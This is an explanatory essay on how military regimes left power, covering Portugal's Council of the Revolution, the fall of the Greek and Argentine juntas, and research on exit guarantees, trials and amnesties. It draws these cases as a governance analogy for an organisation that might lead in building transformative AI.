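# Military regimes that returned power to civilian government, and what they suggest for a project controlling transformative AI

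## What military rule is and why leaving office is dangerous

Military rule is government by officers of the armed forces. It usually starts with a coup, in which part of the army seizes power. Some armies give power back within days, and many others stay for years. The armies that stay have weapons and discipline, yet their governments don't last as long as democracies or other kinds of dictatorship, according to *Military Rule*, a survey of the research by Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014). More often than not, they hold an election among civilians and return to barracks without being forced out.

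An exit is the process by which military rulers leave government, whether by bargain, election or collapse. Huntington (1991), in *How Countries Democratize*, counted 35 countries that moved to or towards democracy between 1974 and 1990, 16 of which had been under military regimes. The rulers led the change in eight of the 16, and they and the opposition brought it about together in five. The regime collapsed only in Argentina, Greece and Panama, each time after a military defeat.

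People who study AI ask how military regimes left office because a single organisation may take the lead in building AI that can match people at most intellectual work (an "AGI project", for artificial general intelligence). That organisation might then hold power that outsiders could not easily take away. Armies have been in roughly that position, and the terms on which they gave up government are on record.

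### Regimes and strongmen

"Military rule" covers two arrangements that end very differently. In a military regime, a group of senior officers governs, and the leader must consult colleagues who can overrule him. A military strongman is a single officer who rules without effective constraint from the others, such as Idi Amin of Uganda, who had many fellow officers murdered. The standard example of a military regime is Brazil from 1964 to 1985, where the generals planned a presidential succession every few years and bargained over it among themselves. Geddes and colleagues treat the officer corps' power to enforce term limits and manage succession as the strongest sign that other officers have influence. They call both arrangements together "military-led autocracy".

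Military rulers rarely start out with personal control of the regime. Just after a coup, any officer with a few hundred troops could remove the leader of the junta (the ruling committee of officers), so the leader has to promise the others a share of spoils and policy. He can make the promise credible by retiring from active duty, which gives him less control over their careers, or by letting someone else control the security services. In a disciplined army, the other officers can promise their support in return, because their subordinates will follow orders. Officers in an army split by ethnic or personal rivalries cannot make that promise, so the leader has good reason to build a civilian party and play the factions off against each other. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet instead stayed on active duty and controlled army promotions for 16 years, and Huntington judged that his government had in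 effect become a personal dictatorship.

### The army as government and the army as institution

Even in a military regime, most officers do not govern. The political scientist Alfred Stepan's distinction between the "military as government" and the "military as institution" is central to Carleton College's *Alfred Stepan's Institutional Theory*. The military as government is the group of officers who hold the presidency and the ministries. The military as institution is the whole organisation, which existed before the coup. O'Brien (2016), in *A Comparison of Leadership in Controlled Military Democratisation*, quotes Stepan and his co-author Juan Linz as saying that the officer corps sees itself as a permanent part of the state, with interests that outlast any one government.

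The military's institutional aims are often mundane. Officers want better pay and faster promotion, they want politicians to keep out of appointments, and they resent party militias and presidential guards. Scholars have listed presidential guards' nicer uniforms among the reasons for coups. Above all, officers value unity, because a divided army cannot fight.

Governing puts that unity at risk. In the first months after the Chilean coup of 1973, some regional commanders killed civilians they took for leftists, while others followed the old legal norms and treated prisoners humanely. The disagreement was serious enough that the junta gave the work of repression to a separate security service. Such services can themselves become a danger. Stepan found that in Brazil, the intelligence agencies that had secured the generals' power became a threat to them, so the generals looked for allies among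 civilians.

The dictator and the officers below him can therefore disagree about leaving office. The dictator may prefer to stay because he runs a greater risk than other officers of prison, exile or death if the regime falls. Officers further down lose less by leaving and may gain a united army. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, concluded that military regimes carry the seeds of their own disintegration. In her account, the factions disagree about what to do but would rather act together than split.

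Scholars understood part of this before the exits of the 1970s. S. E. Finer, a British political scientist, wrote in 1962 that soldiers in power "can neither stay nor go", because they could not give up power or make their rule fully legitimate. He also doubted that soldiers could run a modern economy. Eric Nordlinger's *Soldiers in Politics* was published in 1977 but drew on the earlier experience of countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Sudan. He argued that officers negotiate a return to barracks when political factions threaten the unity of the force. As O'Brien recounts, he sorted armies by ambition: "moderators" hold a veto over civilian governments, "guardians" take office to restore order, and "rulers" set out to change the country. Rulers are the least inclined to leave before they have finished.

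Nobody could assume that an army would stay out of government after leaving it. Huntington later explained that soldiers can give up government easily because they have another profession to resume, but they can also come back for as long as they keep that profession and its weapons. The *ARTT Users Manual* (2017), a guide to a data set on transitions to democracy, lists Nigeria for 1979 and 1999, Turkey for 1973 and 1983, and Thailand for 1974, 1978 and 1992. A country appears more than once only if it lost its democracy in between.

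Later research is mostly consistent with this worry. *Previous military rule and democratic survival* (2021) takes it as established that a history of military rule raises the risk of democratic breakdown, and argues that rule by a group of officers leaves behind a more cohesive and hierarchical army than rule by one man does. Cohesion makes it easier for an army to leave office in an orderly way, but also to take power again. Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization* reports that historically powerful armies are more likely to turn to repression and coups during democratisation.

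### What officers risk, and what they ask for

The gravest risk is punishment. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses data on 280 dictatorships between 1946 and 2010 to report what happened to leaders who lost office when their regimes fell. When another dictatorship followed, 27% avoided death, jail and exile. When democracy followed, 60% did. For leaders of military regimes alone, the figures were 37% and 63%. Democracy was the safer way out, but more than a third of the leaders of military regimes were still killed, jailed or exiled after choosing it or having it forced on them. The figures cover only what happened immediately after leaders left office, so a trial ten years later is not counted.

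Debs, in *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?*, attributes the gap to a former military dictator's skill in violence, which makes him a continuing threat to anyone who replaces him by force. A new dictator therefore has more reason to jail or kill him than an elected government does, because military skill matters less when leaders compete for office through elections. Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* adds that an ex-dictator who threatened to return by force would meet intense public opposition.

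Officers who never held a ministry have their own reasons to worry about civilian rule. An elected government sets the military budget, and it can force out generals it distrusts and build up a rival police force. Disputes over who is to blame for the past can also split the army, as governing did.

To protect themselves from these dangers, departing officers ask for what Huntington calls "exit guarantees". He found that they almost always wanted two. The first was that nobody would prosecute or punish officers for what they had done in power, which usually means an amnesty, a law that bars prosecution for past political crimes or abuses. The second was that civilians would respect the army's role and autonomy, including its leadership of the security ministries and often its control of arms factories and other businesses. Political scientists call such areas "reserved domains", meaning matters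 of policy, money or appointments that elected governments are not allowed to control. Some armies also want a veto over decisions that affect them, through a council or a blocking share of seats.

How much a departing military gets depends on how strong it is when it makes its demands. Civilians in Brazil and Peru had little choice but to accept the army's terms, those in Uruguay bargained some of them down, and those in Greece and Argentina refused them. Geddes argues that the concessions a strong army wins may matter only for a short time after the transition.

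Outgoing rulers can try to make their protections last by writing them into the constitution. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, used data from 1875 to 2004 and found that outgoing dictators were less likely to face severe punishment if they left in force an autocratic constitution, meaning one written under the old regime. Another possible explanation is that powerful dictators could both impose constitutions and escape punishment, whatever the text said. Albertus and Menaldo tested this with instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating causation from correlation, and the result held. *Why Do Military Dictatorships Become Presidential Democracies?* covers 111 democratisations between 1950 and 2017 and suggests that armies can agree among themselves before they leave, and that they prefer institutions in which several office-holders can block change.

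Even if civilians accept all the officers' terms, the officers still face a commitment problem, which is the difficulty of making a promise believable when the person making it will later gain by breaking it. The officers have some leverage while they hold power. Once they give up government, they must rely on courts and a parliament they no longer control, and the next parliament may repeal what this one signed. Civilians also have a commitment problem with the army, because it promises to stay in barracks but keeps its tanks.

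### How often exits led to democracy

More than half of the regime breakdowns between 1946 and 2010 that Geddes and colleagues recorded replaced one autocracy with another, but military regimes are the exception. The table gives the figures from *Military Rule*. In that paper, a dominant-party regime is one where a single party controls office and policy, and a personalist regime is one where a single ruler does, whether or not that ruler is a military officer.

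| Type of regime | Followed by democracy | Forced out | Incumbents ran in the transitional election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military regime | about 62% | about 43% | 19% |
| Dominant-party regime | under 45% | 64% | 83% |
| Personalist regime | 36% | over 90% | 78% |

The last column helps explain the first. Outgoing officers seldom stand for election, and having an incumbent on the ballot is the strongest predictor of government harassment of the opposition in these votes. Officers without a candidate have less reason to cheat.

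The middle column needs some care because *Military Rule* uses "forced out" in two senses. In the text it means insurgency, popular uprising or invasion, while the accompanying chart also counts coups. The difference matters because some officers overthrow a military ruler in order to hand power to civilians. The personalist figure is also unsettled. Geddes and colleagues put it at over 80% in the article that introduced the data.

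Across all types of regime, nearly three-quarters of unforced exits led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five forced exits. Geddes and colleagues do not conclude that unforced exits produce democracy, because they did not control for other features of the country or regime that might explain both. The 62% is a share of regimes that ended, and it describes what came next, whether or not that lasted.

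### Counting every officer

All of this depends on not counting strongmen's regimes as military rule. *Democracy and dictatorship revisited* (Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, 2010) describes a rival data set with a much simpler rule, under which a dictatorship is military if its leader has ever served in the armed forces, leaving aside service in the Second World War. That data set contains 1,737 country-years of military rule (one country for one year) between 1946 and 2008, while Geddes and colleagues find 575. The simpler rule counts both Amin's regime and Hosni Mubarak's Egypt as military.

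The choice of rule can reverse a finding. Researchers who used the simple rule concluded that military dictators were the most likely to fare badly after losing power, while those who used the narrow one concluded that personalist dictators were. Both groups studied many of the same men, since former or serving officers led a little over half of the personalist regimes.

Geddes and colleagues give no figure for all officer-led governments together and say only that readers should not expect the same 62%. Strongmen account for about half of military-led autocracies. If they give way to democracy about as often as personalist rulers in general, a rough guess for the combined share is one half, which would put officer-led governments only a little ahead of dominant parties.

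*Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule* tests the split directly and finds that only regimes in which officers rule together are fragile. They fall more often because they democratise more often, and they are no more likely to be replaced by another dictatorship. This is a problem for Debs's argument, which depends on the dictator's skill in violence. Amin had as much of that skill as any Brazilian general, so strongmen should democratise more often too. The finding fits better with the older idea that officers leave office to preserve the army's unity, which can only happen where other officers have a say.

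Applying the narrow definition takes more judgement than checking whether a ruler wore a uniform. To decide whether other officers could restrain him, Geddes and colleagues ask who controlled the security services and whether he had other officers killed or jailed. Bolivia had leaders with military backgrounds from 1964 to 1979, so a definition based only on the leader's background would treat those years as a single stretch of military rule. Geddes and colleagues divide them into three regimes, and the top commanders governed together only in the one from 1969 to 1971.

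## Portugal, 1974 to 1982: from a soldiers' council to civilian control

On 25 April 1974, a group of middle-ranking officers overthrew the longest-lived dictatorship in Europe. Civilians had run it, first António de Oliveira Salazar and then Marcelo Caetano. Unusually, then, military rule and the transition to democracy began on the same day, and the officers took eight years to leave power.

### Why the captains rebelled

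The rebels called themselves the Armed Forces Movement, or MFA, from its Portuguese name. Portugal had been fighting since 1961 to keep its African colonies, and many of the officers fighting there thought it could not win. In 1973 the government tried to make up a shortage of officers by letting conscripts join the permanent corps after a short course. Career captains resented this because they expected the newcomers to be promoted ahead of them.

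The war moved some of the officers to the left. *Os Pactos MFA-Partidos e as origens do sistema de governo* (Barreira de Sousa, 2019) attributes this to contact with the Marxist-Leninist movements they were fighting and to Communists who had infiltrated the ranks from 1967. The officers' programme promised an elected constituent assembly within a year and an economic strategy against monopolies. Ernesto Melo Antunes, an MFA leader, later said that its drafters had a non-capitalist outlook. According to the text in Eines' *Programa del Moviment de les Forces Armades Portugueses* (2024), the officers claimed to interpret the wishes of the overwhelming majority of the Portuguese, and officers who believe that have less reason to hold an election.

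Linz and Stepan (1996), in *Actors and Contexts*, separate armies that govern through their normal chain of command from armies in which officers such as majors and colonels bypass their superiors and rule. They think the second kind is more dangerous at the start, because one part of the state attacks another and the result can be anything from mass repression to revolution, with procedural democracy the least likely outcome. But the second kind is easier for civilians to deal with later, because senior commanders want their hierarchy back and can tolerate the punishment of rebels who broke the army's own rules. Portugal is one of their cases, so it illustrates the argument better than it tests it.

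### The first pact

General António de Spínola became president after the coup and soon fell out with the MFA. He resigned in September 1974, after a planned demonstration by his supporters failed, and General Francisco da Costa Gomes replaced him. By the end of the year, the more radical officers wanted the MFA to have its own seats in the constituent assembly.

The parties sought a compromise in which they would sign a constitutional agreement with the officers before the election, and in return the officers would stay out of the assembly and let the election go ahead. Mário Soares, the Socialist leader, said in December 1974 that soldiers belonged in their barracks, but he later supported a formal role for the MFA. In February 1975 the MFA presented the parties with 14 points, which included a say over legislation in some areas and a president whom the MFA trusted.

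On 11 March, Spínola was involved in a failed coup, and the parties lost what bargaining power they had. That night, a meeting of officers later known as the "Wild Assembly" voted to create a Council of the Revolution and a permanent MFA Assembly. Most of those present also wanted to cancel the election or postpone it indefinitely. Castaño (2024), in *A pacted transition?*, credits Costa Gomes with stopping them. The parties feared there would be no election at all, so they accepted almost everything the officers asked for and signed the first pact on 11 April.

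The election took place on 25 April 1975, exactly a year after the coup. Radical officers urged voters to cast blank ballots, but only 7% of ballots were blank or void. Turnout was above 90%. The Socialists won about 38% of the vote, the centre-right Popular Democrats (PPD) 26%, the Communists 12% and the conservative CDS 8%. Parties that wanted a pluralist democracy won 72% between them.

The result did not immediately change the government, but it gave the parties a claim to speak for the country that did not depend on the coup. Castaño cites the historian Kenneth Maxwell's view that the radical officers came to regret allowing the vote.

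### 25 November and the second pact

Over the summer, the MFA split. The prime minister, Vasco Gonçalves, wanted a political vanguard to lead the country to socialism, and another group of officers proposed a network of popular assemblies that would have bypassed the constituent assembly. The Socialists and the PPD left the government and held large rallies against Gonçalves. Nine members of the Council published a protest against rule by a minority "revolutionary vanguard", and Gonçalves lost his post. By November, radical forces dominated Lisbon and the south, and moderates and conservatives held the centre and north.

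On 25 November troops under António Ramalho Eanes defeated an uprising by the radicals. Barreira de Sousa calls it a failed Communist coup. In Castaño's account, the Communist Party retreated strategically, which kept it in the government and saved it from the ban some of the victors wanted.

The winning officers worried that the parties would now abandon the pact, so they offered to revise it as long as its "essence" survived. Their first draft still gave the Council a veto over the choice of prime minister. Francisco Sá Carneiro, the PPD leader, called it a military dictatorship with a liberal façade. Even Melo Antunes, who led the talks for the officers, admitted to the Council that the draft involved very strong military intervention in politics. The officers gave up the veto, shortened the list of laws they could block, and dropped a preamble about the army's "historical mission". Both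 sides signed on 26 February 1976.

| | First pact, April 1975 | Second pact, February 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the President | The MFA Assembly together with parliament | Voters, directly |
| MFA Assembly | Kept | Abolished |
| Council of the Revolution | Has powers over the President and the government | Advises the President, reviews laws and legislates for the armed forces |

The second pact also set a timetable. The first parliament would last four years, and only the second parliament could revise the constitution.

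### What the Council could do

The constituent assembly approved the constitution on 2 April 1976, and only the CDS voted against it. Barreira de Sousa compared the constitution with the parties' drafts and both pacts, and concluded that the MFA was the main author of the constitution's system of government.

Under that constitution, 14 officers sat on the Council with the President, the chief and vice-chief of the general staff, and the heads of the army, navy and air force. The President was the only member chosen by voters. The Council could rule on whether a bill was constitutional before the President signed it, and it could strike down laws already in force. It took advice from a Constitutional Commission of four judges, four distinguished citizens and a Council member with the casting vote, but it could ignore that advice. It also advised on the appointment and dismissal of prime ministers.

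The Portuguese government's *Programa do Governo Constitucional* (1976) describes how parliament and the Council divided legislative power over military matters: parliament alone could legislate on the organisation of national defence, while the Council made the laws on the organisation, functioning and discipline of the armed forces. Parliament did not use its power until 1982. It voted on the military budget every year, but the government had no part in drafting it. Because military matters were a reserved domain, Linz and Stepan count the transition as incomplete until the constitution changed.

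The Council used much less power than it had. Carrilho, in *Da consolidação tutelada ao predomínio civil democrático*, found that it sent laws back to parliament only twice in six years.

### How Eanes emptied it

Eanes won the presidential election of June 1976 with 61.6% of the vote. The Socialists, the PPD and the CDS backed him because they wanted a candidate whom the army would obey. He also became chief of the general staff, which worried some of the officers he had beaten. One of them, Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, a leader of the radical wing who had come second with 16.5%, warned that Eanes could become a dictator.

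A month after taking office, Eanes told the five of the Council's 18 members who also commanded troops that they had to choose between the two jobs. Two kept their commands and left the Council. Three kept their seats, although Vasco Lourenço was allowed to keep commanding the Lisbon region as well. Eanes also changed the appointment rules so that the President chose the service chiefs and only had to consult the Council.

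In *The military and democratic consolidation*, Castaño used the Council's minutes to trace what happened next. The Council made only four of the 275 proposals to promote officers to general. The services made the other 271, and the Council rejected eight of them. Within weeks of the new rules, one member complained that the army's bureaucracy was favouring the "colonels", who had stayed out of the coup, over the "captains" who had made it. In 1977 the Council approved a new disciplinary code that required strict political neutrality from all soldiers.

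### The revision of 1982

An alliance of right-wing parties won a majority in 1979 and wanted to abolish the Council, but the constitution still could not be changed. The alliance hoped to get round the required two-thirds majority by holding a referendum, and for that it needed a friendly president. President Eanes made a deal with the Socialists, who would support his re-election if he ruled out a referendum and gave up his post as chief of the general staff. He won in December 1980 with 56% of the vote.

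The alliance now needed Socialist votes. Both sides agreed to abolish the Council, but the alliance also wanted to weaken the President and remove the constitution's commitment to socialism. Soares accepted limits on the President's powers but kept the economic clauses. Parliament passed the revision on 12 August 1982 with 195 votes out of 250, and the Council ceased to exist at the end of September.

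A new Constitutional Court took over the Council of the Revolution's review of laws, a Council of State took over its role of advising the President, and the Higher National Defence Council took over some of its military functions. The armed forces now answered to the government. The National Defence Act of 1982 put this into ordinary law by placing the forces under the Ministry of Defence and giving the government the right to propose the service chiefs, whom the President would appoint.

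### Why the officers gave way

The timetable in the second pact is the simplest explanation for the Council's abolition, but it only determined when parliament could act. It did not require parliament to abolish the Council, which the Communists wanted to keep. Castaño (2025), in *A revisão constitucional de 1982, a extinção do Conselho da Revolução*, warns against treating the abolition as inevitable, since both soldiers and civilians tried to obstruct the revision. I think the timetable mattered mainly because it delayed the fight over the Council.

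Abolishing the Council early would probably have provoked the officers who wanted it to be more active, as Castaño argues. By 1982 those officers had far less power to resist.

Election results alone cannot explain Portugal's return to civilian control. Radical officers disregarded the vote of April 1975, and the army began to abide by it only after the officers who respected it had won on 25 November. Foreign money and the prospect of joining the European Community also helped the moderate parties.

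There is some evidence that the Council's members were exhausted. In 1978 members complained that the Council was in no position to mediate anything. But in July 1982 several of them were still urging Eanes to dissolve parliament, which would have stopped the constitutional revision.

The restored military hierarchy is the explanation with the most evidence behind it. By 1982 the men who had made the coup sat on the Council, while other officers commanded the military regions. The service chiefs, who also sat on the Council, openly opposed its political role, and in 1980 the head of the army said that the Council's poor image had not damaged his branch. We would expect this from Linz and Stepan's argument, because the army as an institution could give up the Council without feeling that it had lost.

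A restored chain of command would also have obeyed a president who wanted to keep power. Eanes disliked the 1982 revision, which reduced his own powers, and he could have dissolved parliament, but he let it pass. Castaño gives him much of the credit. It is hard to say how the military's exit from power would have gone under another president.

The officers also had less to fear from giving up power than most military rulers do. They had ended a dictatorship, and few of them needed an amnesty for what they had done in power. The Assembleia Constituinte's *Constituição da República Portuguesa* (1976) credits the MFA in its preamble with overthrowing "the fascist regime".

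### What became of them

Eanes remained president until 1986, when Soares became the first civilian to hold the office under the new constitution. Lourenço lost the Lisbon command after a quarrel over his promotion, and the head of the army lost his post in the same dispute. In the 1980s a court convicted Otelo over his role in FP-25, an armed far-left group, and parliament passed an amnesty for its members in 1996. When former officers compiled an account of the revolution, they asked everyone in the military who had taken part to contribute, but according to Liga dos Combatentes' *A Revolução dos Cravos* (2023), not all of them agreed.

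## Greece and Argentina, 1974 to 1983: juntas that fell after military defeat

The Portuguese officers had almost two years to bargain over their place in a new constitution, while the Greek junta had one afternoon. The Argentine junta had sixteen months, but by then it had very little leverage.

### Greece: from Cyprus to Karamanlis

A group of colonels led by Georgios Papadopoulos seized power in Athens on 21 April 1967. In 1973, Papadopoulos tried to turn the regime into a limited democracy with a strong president and an army ready to step in. That November, after troops had crushed a student occupation of the Athens Polytechnic, the hardliner Dimitrios Ioannidis overthrew him and ruled from behind a nominal president, General Phaedon Gizikis. Turkey's generals managed a transition similar to the one Papadopoulos had planned in 1983 and kept their privileges. Tzortzis (2022), in *"Corrective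 Intervention" versus "Unfinished Revolution"*, argues that Greek officers wrecked a plan that would have protected them because their regime consisted of factions that pursued short-term interests and could not agree on how to leave power, while the Turkish army acted through its chain of command.

Greek officers had therefore rejected an exit that would have protected them, eight months before they had to give up power without protection. In July 1974 Ioannidis backed a coup against Archbishop Makarios, the president of Cyprus, apparently to unite the island with Greece. Turkey invaded on 20 July. Ioannidis ordered a general mobilisation, which The Independent's *Obituary* of Gizikis describes as a "humiliating shambles". Greece and Turkey never went to full-scale war, so the defeat was partly that the Greek army turned out not to be ready for one. This was especially damaging because the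 army saw itself as the guardian of the country's sovereignty and had often entered politics on that basis, as Katsikas (2017) points out in *Transitional Justice after the Collapse of Dictatorship in Greece (1974–2000)*.

On 23 July Gizikis met the chief of the general staff and the heads of the army, navy and air force. They decided to hand government to civilians, then called in Ioannidis and made him accept the decision. An hour later Gizikis was discussing the details with politicians from before the dictatorship. They chose Konstantinos Karamanlis, a conservative former prime minister who had lived in Paris since 1963, and he took office in the early hours of 24 July. He called an election for 17 November, which his New Democracy party won (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus marks anniversary of 1974 coup d'etat*, 2026). *Actors and Contexts* uses Greece as its example of why interim governments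 built around party leaders hold elections quickly, because they have no revolution to complete first.

The Greek commanders still had the army after they gave up government. *The consolidation of democracy and the populist decade 1974–90* (Clogg, 2014) describes Karamanlis's resources as minimal compared with the military power structure he faced. In February 1975 the government uncovered a plot by young officers to free the jailed junta leaders and set up a new military regime. *Coup plot in Greece fails* (N.Z. Press Association) reported at least 28 arrests. The defence minister dismissed the plotters as "a few unrepentant fools".

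### The Greek trials

The men who had carried out the 1967 coup went on trial that summer for high treason and insurrection. Papadopoulos refused to enter a plea and said he would answer only to history and the Greek people. On 23 August 1975 the court sentenced him and his two chief aides, Stylianos Pattakos and Nikolaos Makarezos, to death. Time's *Greece*, written that week, lists 20 defendants: eight others received life sentences, seven received between five and 20 years, and two went free. Proto Thema's *When we say life, we mean life* (2025) gives 24 defendants and 22 convictions.

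Within two hours of the verdict, the government signalled that it would spare the three men, and the cabinet commuted their sentences to life imprisonment on 25 August. The opposition was furious. Karamanlis wanted to avoid a cycle of revenge and to take Greece into the European Community, which had frozen its association with the country under the colonels. On 29 August he told an audience of officers and soldiers that "when we say life, we mean life".

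A separate court-martial tried 32 members of the military police for abusing prisoners, and several of the main witnesses against them were retired officers. The longest sentence was 23 years. Amnesty International's *The First Torturers' Trial 1975* (1977) explains that Greek law had no crime of torture, so the prosecutor had to rely on misdemeanour charges such as bodily injury and abuse of authority. The court could impose long sentences only because some of the victims were officers who outranked the men who beat them. This fits Linz and Stepan's argument that an army will tolerate the punishment of a faction that broke the army's own rules.

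The courts were much more lenient with everyone else. Amnesty International concluded that there would have been almost no torture trials without private lawsuits by former prisoners, because prosecutors rarely acted on their own. In January 1976 the government gave victims three months to sue most officials, and six months for senior ones. Courts then dismissed two-thirds of the private cases as one day late because they counted three months as 90 days. A former deputy head of the Athens security police paid a fine of £750 instead of serving ten months. Appeal courts suspended or halved most of the military policemen's sentences, although the three worst offenders still faced between 17 and 22 years.

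The Greek army got no amnesty, but few of its serving officers had much to fear from the courts. It's not clear how far the government intended this. It told Amnesty International that the deadline was meant to speed up the trials.

The Greek junta's leaders stayed in prison for a long time. In December 1990 a conservative government announced a plan to free seven of the eight still in jail, which the former Socialist prime minister Andreas Papandreou called an insult to the Greek people (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The government dropped the plan after a public outcry. Papadopoulos was still serving his sentence when he died in 1999, as was Ioannidis when he died in 2010. Reuters reported that Ioannidis had a second life sentence for the killing of students in 1973.

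### Argentina: defeat and the self-amnesty

Argentina's armed forces took power in March 1976 and governed through a junta of the heads of the army, navy and air force. They secretly kidnapped, tortured and killed people they regarded as subversives. Unlike the Greek colonels, the Argentine officers did this through the regular chain of command. A truth commission later documented 8,960 disappearances, and human rights groups put the total at around 30,000.

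Argentina's regime was in trouble before the Falklands War. Gillespie's *From Authoritarian Crises to Democratic Transitions* reviews the competing explanations. By 1980 top generals were openly criticising the government's economic policy as companies went bankrupt and capital fled. General Roberto Viola became president in 1981 but lasted only nine months, caught between an alliance of opposition parties and the army commander, Leopoldo Galtieri, who opposed elections and removed him in December. Galtieri needed a quick success, and in April 1982 he invaded the Falkland Islands, which Britain held and Argentina claimed.

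Some scholars credit popular protest with bringing down the regime. Gillespie doubts this, because protest was weak for the first five years, and anyone who credits it has to explain why society could not defeat the generals sooner. Andrés Fontana, one of the scholars he reviews, argues that the invasion came from the regime's internal logic, and that victory could have delayed democracy for a long time by reuniting the armed forces. If Fontana is right, the defeat mattered a great deal, but mainly because the officers were already divided.

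Argentina surrendered on 14 June 1982. Galtieri fell within days, and a retired general, Reynaldo Bignone, took over to prepare the military's exit from power. His was what *Evening the Score* (Shain and Berat 1993) calls an incumbent caretaker government, in which members of the outgoing elite manage the transition. By contrast, Greece's commanders had handed power to civilians before any election. Bignone's government had more than a year to protect the officers, and it kept some control for the rest of 1982 because the public was slow to mobilise.

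Argentina's armed forces wanted immunity from prosecution but had nothing to offer in return. The only threat they had left was another coup, and nobody believed they would attempt one. Fontana adds that the parties chose their tactics well, signing no pact and avoiding unrest that would have given hardliners an excuse for a crackdown. Uruguay's generals were also unpopular and without a party of their own, but Gillespie notes that they won limited concessions because their regime had not broken down as much.

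In September 1983, five weeks before the election, the military government passed a self-amnesty covering crimes committed by both the armed forces and the guerrillas between May 1973 and June 1982. Under Argentine criminal law, a defendant benefits from the most lenient law in force at any point since the crime, so an ordinary repeal would not have removed the protection. Ítalo Luder, the Peronist candidate for president, accepted this reasoning. Raúl Alfonsín of the Radical Party promised to annul the law, meaning that Congress would treat it as never having been valid. He won with about 52% of the vote, and the new Congress annulled the law in December.

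### The trial of the juntas

Days after taking office, Alfonsín ordered the prosecution of the nine commanders who had sat on the first three juntas. He let the military courts go first, hoping that the armed forces would punish their own leaders. The highest military court reported in September 1984 that it found nothing objectionable in the commanders' orders, and a civilian appeals court took over the case.

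The hearings began in April 1985, and more than 800 witnesses testified. On 9 December the judges sentenced General Jorge Videla and Admiral Emilio Massera to life imprisonment, Viola to 17 years, Admiral Armando Lambruschini to eight and Brigadier Orlando Agosti to four and a half. They acquitted the other four, including Galtieri, although a military court later convicted him over his conduct of the war.

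Alfonsín had said during his campaign that he would distinguish between officers who gave the orders, those who obeyed them and those who went beyond them, and he expected to try few in the last two groups. But the judges told prosecutors to pursue lower-ranking officers, and victims could bring cases themselves. Hundreds of men who had been captains and lieutenants in 1976 now commanded units and faced trial.

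### What the army won back

In December 1986 Congress passed the Full Stop law, which gave courts 60 days to charge anyone else. The law backfired because judges worked through their summer holiday and charged several hundred officers before the deadline.

At Easter 1987 a major refused to appear in court on torture charges, and Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico occupied an army base outside Buenos Aires in support of officers facing such charges. Huge crowds came out to defend the government. The army's commanders formally obeyed Alfonsín, but he could not find units willing to attack the rebels. He flew to the base and persuaded Rico to surrender. In June Congress passed the Due Obedience law, which presumed that officers up to lieutenant colonel had acted under orders they could not resist. The law did not cover rape or the theft of prisoners' children.

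Alfonsín denied that he had made a deal with Rico, and the law did resemble his original plan. Still, Congress passed it within two months of a mutiny over the same issue. The mutineers had not tried to take over the government and probably couldn't have, but they only needed other soldiers to refuse to fight them.

Officers rebelled again in January and December 1988. Carlos Menem, a Peronist who became president in 1989, pardoned more than 200 people that October, including mutineers and officers awaiting trial. The last revolt came on 3 December 1990, and this time loyal troops crushed it within a day. Most officers no longer faced prosecution by then, so they had little reason to join. Menem pardoned Videla, Massera and Viola a few weeks later, the same week the Greek government announced its plan to release the colonels. Fear of the army alone can't explain that pardon, because the army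 had just put down the rebels on his orders.

*Actors and Contexts* suggests that soldiers out of office have collective reasons to resist a new government when trials threaten the group, which may explain why the two armies behaved so differently after defeat. In Greece, the courts mostly punished the military police and the men behind two coups. In Argentina, any officer who had served in a regional command in the 1970s could expect a summons. Defeat had left both armies without the guarantees that other armies won before leaving power, but Argentine officers still had weapons and comrades who would not fire on them, and that was enough to win them protection four years later.

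The Full Stop and Due Obedience laws protected officers for about as long as the army remained a threat to the government. Budget cuts and the end of conscription shrank the army in the 1990s, and the officers of 1976 retired. Judges found ways around the laws, starting with prosecutions for the theft of children, which the laws had never covered. Congress annulled both laws in 2003, and the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2005 and struck down pardons in 2007. No military unit mutinied in response. By the end of 2023 prosecutors had counted more than 1,100 people convicted of crimes under the dictatorship, and trials were continuing. Videla received a new life sentence in 2010 and died in prison in 2013.

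### Whether trials help new democracies

Argentina's experience can be used to argue for or against trials. The trials provoked four mutinies, but the country has remained a democracy since 1983. Political scientists have also compared many countries, though they have not all measured the same thing.

Snyder and Vinjamuri (2003), in *Trials and Errors*, examined 32 cases of civil war since 1989. They concluded that trials did little to deter further violence and that amnesties worked well where a government could enforce them. They argued that trials help once institutions are strong enough to contain the defendants, so a new government should strike a bargain first and build the courts afterwards. The accused in these wars often still led armed groups, unlike Argentina's commanders when they were tried in 1985.

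*The Impact of Human Rights Trials in Latin America* (Sikkink and Walling, 2007) compared state violence before and after trials began. Repression fell in 11 of the 14 Latin American countries that had at least two years of trials, and the paper found no case in which trials had brought down a democracy. The comparison is limited because repression usually falls when a dictatorship ends, with or without trials, and governments may hold trials only when they already feel safe.

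In *Behind Bars and Bargains*, Dancy, Marchesi, Olsen and colleagues (2019) studied a worldwide sample of democratising countries, using statistical controls to account for some of the differences between governments that prosecute and governments that forgive. Trials were associated with better protection from torture, killing and other physical abuse, and amnesties with better protection of civil and political rights, such as free speech and voting. The two policies therefore seem to help in different ways, and a country can use both, as Argentina did. Controls cannot rule out every hidden difference between governments, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that either policy is simply harmful.

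### Whether trials teach other rulers to stay

These studies cover the effects of trials and amnesties on the countries where they took place. The harder objection is that trials may keep dictators in power in other countries. A general who sees a neighbouring country's former president go to prison may decide never to leave office, and the people he rules would suffer as a result.

Escribà-Folch and Wright (2015), in *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival*, tested whether dictatorships were less likely to democratise when neighbouring countries prosecuted human rights abusers. They found this effect only in personalist dictatorships. They argue that a party or an army survives the transition and can protect its members, while a single ruler has no institution to protect him once he leaves office. The objection that prosecutions discourage dictators from giving up power is therefore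 strongest for strongmen and weakest for regimes in which officers rule together, which are also the most likely to give up power.

Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found a similar pattern among individual leaders. After Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities became much less likely than other leaders to go into exile. This makes exile, one of the safer ways to remove a dictator, harder to use.

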